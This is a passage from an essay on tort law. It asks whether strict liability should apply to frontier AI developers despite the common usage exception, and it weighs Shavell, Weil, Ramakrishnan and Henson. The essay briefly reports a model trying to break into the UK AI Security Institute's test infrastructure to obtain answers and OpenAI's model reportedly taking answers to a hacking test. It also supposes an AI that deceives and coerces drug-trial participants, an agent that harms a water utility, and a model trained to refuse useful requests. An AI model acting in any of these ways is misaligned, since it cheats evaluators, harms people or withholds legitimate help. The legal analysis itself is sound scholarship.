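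Sellers don't always escape strict liability. The Washington Court of Appeals imposed it on the dealer in the chlorine case. No one had turned the tank into a weapon, which distinguishes the case from *Burkett*. The judges were unsure enough of their ruling that they also decided the other claims, in case the state's supreme court reversed them.

If courts apply the seller rule to open-weight releases but not to a company's own service, a developer could reduce its exposure to strict liability by giving up control of its model. This would be a perverse incentive, since the developer needs that control to stop misuse. The five-year rule in the Future of Life Institute's bill would remove much of the advantage for catastrophic harm.

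### Uncommon is not enough

A plaintiff who overcomes both objections must still show that a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care. Weil believes the evidence supports this finding for catastrophic misuse and for models that pursue aims their developers never intended, but he expects the question to be "controversial".

A developer would probably respond with the reasoning in *New Meadows*. The court there accepted that some leaks from gas pipes were unavoidable and asked only whether care could reduce the risk until it was no longer high. Munson noted that gas accidents killed fewer than 25 people a year nationwide. An AI company could point to testing, monitoring and staged release, but it has no comparable safety record for models whose abilities are new. It would also find it harder to rely on regulation, which Ramakrishnan calls "anemic" for the development and release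 of these models.

Porcaro uses the breaches during OpenAI's testing to show that advanced AI creates a risk no one can fully remove, but he also says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If better safeguards would have prevented the breaches, they help plaintiffs show negligence rather than a risk that remains despite reasonable care. His other example is better evidence of such a risk. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, reported that one model tried to break into the institute's own test infrastructure to find answers to an impossible task.

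None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone. OpenAI's model reportedly took answers to a hacking test, and Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for physical harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids the problem by classifying frontier development as ultrahazardous only when it causes a catastrophe, which includes significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A court applying the Third Restatement, however, has to assess the risk of the activity, not just the result. The residents who drank the untreated water would have the required physical injuries, but they would still need evidence that even a carefully built and monitored agent poses a highly significant risk of causing them.

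## Should a dangerous activity escape strict liability because it is common?

Even with that evidence, the residents in the water case would lose under the Third Restatement if the court decided that supplying an AI service is common. Shavell considers this rule a mistake for every activity. He would have courts impose strict liability on any activity that is dangerous enough, however common it is.

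Shavell's argument begins with a single actor. Under negligence, a construction firm may keep an old crane because victims would struggle to prove that it needed a new one. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for every crane accident, so it will buy the new crane if it costs less than the harm it would prevent. Strict liability also affects how often people do dangerous things. Shavell imagines a car trip on which proper care costs the driver $50 and the expected harm to others is $70. The trip is worth making only if the driver gains more than $120 from it. A careful driver who is liable only for negligence can ignore the $70 and will make any trip worth more than $50.

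Neither effect depends on how many other people own cranes or drive cars. If strict liability makes one actor safer at an acceptable cost, it does so whether there is one such actor in town or thousands. Shavell also states this mathematically. Let total welfare be W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ, where each term covers one actor and the people that actor endangers, and depends only on them and on that actor's liability rule. If strict liability for the first actor raises W₁, it raises the total, however large n is.

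On this view, an exemption does the most harm when the activity is common, because society loses the added safety of strict liability in more cases. In 2015, vehicle accidents in the United States killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists. Shavell supposes that keeping a poisonous snake is as dangerous to the neighbors as driving is to cyclists. It would then be better to exempt the few snake owners and hold the many drivers strictly liable, but the present rule does the reverse.

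The mathematical version assumes that the danger one actor creates doesn't depend on what the others do. This assumption is less reliable for frontier AI, because each new model adds less danger as similar ones spread. But a court can account for this when it assesses the danger, so it doesn't need a separate rule about common activities.

Ramakrishnan questions whether negligence ignores the decision to engage in an activity. Weil argues that negligence can't hold a developer liable when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Most frontier models differ from that drug because they are useful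 to most of their users. If releasing such a model is reasonable on balance, the victims bear the remaining harm under negligence, and the developer can ignore that harm when it decides how many more models to release.

### When people endanger one another

In 1972, the law professor George Fletcher made a moral argument that partly supports the exception. He argued that victims have a right to compensation for harm from a risk greater than and different from any they impose on the defendant, even if the defendant was not negligent. When risks are reciprocal, meaning that people endanger one another to roughly the same degree, he would require negligence, as in his standard example of drivers on the same road.

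Shavell points out that many common activities, such as running a railroad or piping gas, impose risks on people who don't impose similar risks in return. Fletcher's principle would make railroad and gas companies strictly liable for these risks, but the common usage exception may protect them.

Shavell also thinks that strict liability can help when the risks are reciprocal. He imagines a community of identical farmers who burn their fields to clear underbrush. The fires sometimes spread, and each farmer loses $500 a year. A precaution that costs each farmer $100 a year, such as having helpers ready to put out a spreading fire, would prevent all of these losses. Farmers don't take it under negligence law because a court would have no evidence that helpers were available. Under strict liability, a farmer who skipped the precaution would have to pay for the neighbors' losses, so every farmer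 takes it. Each then spends $100 instead of losing $500, a gain of $400 a year.

Making these farmers liable to one another is useful because the threat of liability prevents the fires, so no one has to pay. This is true even though, if the fires continued, each farmer would collect about as often as pay. It doesn't refute Fletcher on his own terms, because he considered such effects irrelevant to what fairness requires. But every farmer in the example would prefer strict liability, so it is hard to see whom his principle protects.

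Fletcher's principle mostly favors people injured by frontier AI, since they rarely endanger the developer in return. The risks are closer to reciprocal among businesses whose agents visit and may damage one another's websites. Even so, strict liability could be better for all these businesses if each could cheaply restrict its agent in ways a court would never learn about.

### Valuable activities and familiar dangers

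William Landes and Richard Posner defended the exception on economic grounds in 1987. They presumed that uncommon activities are not very valuable, so strict liability would lead people to give up many of the dangerous ones. They presumed that common activities are valuable, so people would continue them despite strict liability, which would achieve little. Posner repeated the presumption as a judge in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid* (1990), where he wrote that because one activity was uncommon, there was "no presumption that it was a highly valuable activity".

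Shavell sees no basis for this presumption. A builder who pays for blasting may value it as much as another builder values earth-moving equipment, and someone with a pet snake may enjoy it as much as a poodle owner enjoys a poodle. He suspects that Landes and Posner confused the total value of an activity, which is larger when more people do it, with its value to each person. People can also do less of an activity they value, or do it more carefully, without giving it up.

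The presumption fits frontier AI poorly. Few companies train these models, but they are unlikely to spend so much on an activity of little value to them. Besides deciding whether to train a model, they can delay its release, restrict a dangerous capability or test for longer, and strict liability could affect each of these decisions.

Another defense of the exception is that people guard against dangers they know about. For example, passersby keep away from a neighbor's powered hedge clipper, but tenants may not know that someone in their building keeps a poisonous snake. Shavell accepts this but thinks it shows only that some common activities aren't very dangerous. Those activities would escape strict liability even without the exception because they don't meet the danger requirement. The exception matters only for activities that remain dangerous after everyone has taken care.

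Negligence gives victims more reason to be careful than strict liability does, since they bear the loss when no one was at fault. Shavell thinks this advantage is usually minor because people have strong reasons to avoid serious injury under any liability rule. It is especially minor for the worst harms people fear from AI. For example, the residents had no practical way to protect themselves from an agent inside the water utility's network.

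### Does strict liability chill useful work?

In 1873 a New York court refused to hold a company strictly liable for the explosion of its steam boiler. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," it explained. The court feared that strict liability would suppress valuable common activities, whereas Landes and Posner thought it would hardly affect them.

Shavell argues that a business that cuts back because it has to pay for the harm it causes was doing too much of the activity before. Weil (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that strict liability would discourage innovation only when the innovation's risks exceed its expected benefits.

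Shavell surveyed the law of more than twenty other countries and found none that limits strict liability to uncommon activities. In 1930, France's highest court held a department store liable after the store's delivery truck struck a girl, although no one could show that the driver had been negligent. French law now generally makes people strictly liable for harm from things under their control, including cars, trains and elevators. Shavell knows of no special concern in France about the amount or cost of litigation.

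The survey provides weaker evidence from countries that make little use of strict liability. German courts leave it almost entirely to the legislature, and Australia has practically none. These countries don't need an exception, so its absence doesn't show that they would impose strict liability for common activities. But France shows that a modern economy can function without the exception.

### Benefits that the actor isn't paid for

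Shavell's answer to the worry that strict liability will discourage useful activities assumes that whoever pays for the harm also receives the benefits. This isn't true of an activity with external benefits, which go to people who don't pay for them. A railroad, for instance, may benefit a town by more than it can collect in fares.

He gives the example of a firm whose blasting causes $5,000 of harm and $1,000 of external benefits per job. The firm should have to pay the difference, $4,000, so that its price reflects the net harm to others. Neither liability rule alone makes the firm pay that amount.

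| Rule | Added to the price of each job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | Too much blasting |
| Strict liability | $5,000 | Too little blasting |
| Strict liability and a $1,000 subsidy | $4,000 | The right amount |

Without a subsidy, the better rule depends on the size of the external benefits, among other things. If those benefits were $4,500, the ideal charge would be $500, and negligence would come much closer to that amount than strict liability would.

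Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability for AI, because a general-purpose technology is especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for it. He cites Keith Hylton's *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008) on why external benefits matter to the choice between strict liability and negligence. Hylton's theory would support the common usage exception if common activities usually had larger external benefits than uncommon ones. Supplying electricity probably does have large external benefits, but hunting has no obvious benefit for the hikers it endangers. Vaccine research is uncommon, yet it helps many people who never pay for it.

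An activity's prevalence therefore seems a poor guide to its external benefits. Training a frontier model is uncommon, so the exception might not protect a developer even if the external benefits were enormous. Factor (f) of the Second Restatement, value to the community, addresses those benefits more directly.

### Would a subsidy solve the problem?

Weil applies Shavell's remedy to AI. He would hold developers strictly liable and use grants, tax credits or prizes to reward the kinds of AI development that benefit others. He considers excusing developers from paying for harm a badly targeted subsidy, which makes sense only if liability would reduce benefits to others by more than it reduced harm, and if the government had no more precise way to reward those benefits. He notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to AI subsidies.

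Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change what a developer lets its model do. Suppose that writing a certain kind of security code earns the developer $1 per request and gives other people $10 of benefit they don't pay for. A few users misuse the code, so each request causes $3 of expected harm. Answering the request is worth $8 to society, but a strictly liable developer loses $2 and will train its model to refuse. A billion-dollar grant doesn't change this, because the company receives it whether or not the model answers.

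A payment of $10 for each request would change it. Shavell's subsidy works this way, since the blasting firm receives $1,000 for each job. His result therefore still holds in principle, and the dispute is over whether a government could measure the benefits of thousands of different model behaviors. Ramakrishnan thinks that this would take a great deal of expertise and that legislatures are unlikely to try. He is probably right, because even the developers can't foresee all the uses of their models.

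Under negligence, a court still has to measure benefits. The developer pays only if writing the code was unreasonable, and the court can't decide that without considering what the code was good for. Its task is easier than a subsidy agency's, since it judges one injury instead of setting a price for every capability. But it can make mistakes, and Ramakrishnan concedes that fear of lawsuits could make developers too cautious under negligence as well. He would have judges dismiss weak claims early. Weil thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

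Ramakrishnan's best examples of lost benefits are ordinary ones, such as a model that refuses to discuss safe doses of a common medicine. These are strong evidence against strict liability for everything AI does, but weaker evidence against strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, because answering such questions would rarely meet the danger requirement. His evidence that liability can drive useful products off the market comes from vaccines, whose makers faced strict products liability, a different doctrine. Neither he nor Weil estimates how much benefit strict liability would eliminate or how much harm it would prevent.

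### Harm that a developer can't pay for

Shavell's central argument also assumes that the actor can pay for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, and it would then survive. Ramakrishnan cites two of Shavell's own articles from the 1980s, among other works, for this point.

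Weil would address the problem by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

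That is 200 times the victim's own loss. Weil acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to approve such high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Without a reform of this kind, strict liability may do least for safety when the possible harm is largest. This problem arises whether or not the activity is common, so it doesn't help justify the exception.

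### Henson's proposal to drop the factor for AI

Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) reaches Shavell's conclusion, but only for AI and for different reasons. Henson applies the Second Restatement's six factors to software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The software measured illness by past spending on patients, so it overlooked many Black patients. According to a study she cites, Black patients' share of those selected would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent if the software had selected patients by actual illness.

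Such AI tools are used on about 200 million people a year in the United States, so Henson accepts that they are widely used. The Third Restatement's drafters treated common use as a sign of public acceptance, but she answers that people can't accept a risk they don't know about. In a Pew survey, only 30 percent of Americans recognized all six examples of AI in everyday life. Henson also describes Dolores Millam, whose insurer stopped paying for her nursing home soon after an algorithm predicted that she would need 15 days there. Her doctor had told her to stay off her broken leg for at least six weeks. Millam learned about the algorithm only through litigation.

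Henson would therefore remove common usage and the suitability of the place from the test for AI. She would add a factor for harm that was unforeseeable even with reasonable care, and would let a court impose strict liability on that factor alone. She compares AI with nuclear energy, which Congress described in 1946 as a field with "unknown factors". Nuclear energy became more predictable as engineers gained experience, but she expects AI to become less predictable as it grows more complex.

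Her point about public awareness answers the argument from acceptance well, but it is a weaker reason to ignore common usage altogether, because many people now use chatbots knowingly. She also argues that courts sometimes impose strict liability on common activities. Her example is the Second Restatement's rule for aircraft that damage property on the ground, but most courts now require negligence in those cases.

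The nuclear comparison supports strict liability for technologies that no one fully understands, whether or not they are common. But Henson's new factor is hard to reconcile with the Third Restatement, which requires a foreseeable risk. The factor also might not cover her main example, the harm to Black patients. She says that a court could find this harm foreseeable, since spending is an obviously flawed measure of illness, and that foreseeable harms may be better suited to negligence.

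Henson would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and a cap on companies' liability, following the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which did this for nuclear operators. Weil rejects that model. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but no one knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the largest disasters themselves.

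### Legislation

Even Ramakrishnan, who opposes strict liability for AI developers, agrees that a statute can impose it despite the common usage exception. Legislation is also the only practical way to adopt Shavell's full remedy, which combines liability with a subsidy, because courts can't create subsidies.

Another reason Weil prefers legislation is that a statute can make companies expect liability, and so change their behavior, before anyone is hurt. Courts may take years to settle the question of liability. He would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither get affordable coverage nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself couldn't deploy the model.

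None of the measures from 2025 and 2026 that Ramakrishnan lists classifies frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under products liability principles. California has enacted a law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and another that allows suits over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Bills in Michigan and Florida would allow suits on behalf of minors harmed by such chatbots. California and New York require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and California's statute refers to developers "taking due care", a term from negligence law.

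Congress could also prevent states from acting. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed federal proposals for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which he thought would leave a "regulatory vacuum". He was answering Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who supported a moratorium partly because he feared that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers.
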